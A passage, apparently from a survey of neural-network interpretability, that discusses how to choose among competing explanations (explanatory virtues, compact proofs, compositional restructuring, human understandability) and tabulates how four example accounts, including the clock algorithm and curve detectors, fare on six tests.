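If several explanations fit, researchers need other grounds for preferring one. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science for a list of explanatory virtues, including accuracy, precision and simplicity. They also value explanations that identify causes and mechanisms. They think well of compact proofs because several of these virtues make such a proof better. A more precise explanation allows a better guarantee, and a simpler one allows a shorter proof.

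In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of explanation as an optimisation problem. They measure how faithful and how complex an explanation is, and propose restructuring a network into simpler parts without changing what it computes. If this worked for large networks, a computer could search for explanations without a person judging each one.

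A description that is simple by a formal measure may not be simple for a person. A proof with two million steps is far shorter than one with 140 trillion, but nobody can read either. People can understand a chip with thousands of transistors because the explanation has levels, with only a few parts at each level. A shorter description without levels could be harder to follow. Length is easy to measure, but the direct test would be to teach people the explanation and see whether they can predict new cases without running the network.

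The table below applies the six tests to the clock algorithm and to three accounts from earlier sections: the map of attractors and saddles for the three-bit memory, the circuit behind the curve detectors, and operative dimensions. The scores are judgements, and a different choice of experiments could change some of them.

| Test | Three-bit memory | Curve detectors | Operative dimensions | Clock algorithm |
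|---|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Yes, for pulses of unfamiliar sizes | Mostly, but not for sudden jumps in response | Partly: good for the other choice, poor for the other context | Yes, but any correct method of adding would pass |
| Interventions | Partly: researchers varied the pulses, not the weights | Partly: hand-built units can replace the trained ones | Yes: removing the other dimensions does little harm | Yes: only the five frequencies matter |
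| Rebuilding | Partly: linear systems imitate networks trained alongside them | Yes, from a short program | Partly: the simpler matrix reuses trained weights | Partly: formulas can replace 433 of 512 hidden units |
| Measured share | No figure | Partly: "mostly" restores performance | Yes: 15 or 29 dimensions out of 100 are enough | Yes: 95% of the variance in the scores |
| Only account | Untested | No: a continuous ring also fits | No: the result depends on which states researchers sample | Partly: measurements can rule out the pizza, but not every rival |
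| Grasp | Yes | Yes, because the detectors are rotated copies | Partly: it gives the number of directions but not their roles | Yes, with some trigonometry |
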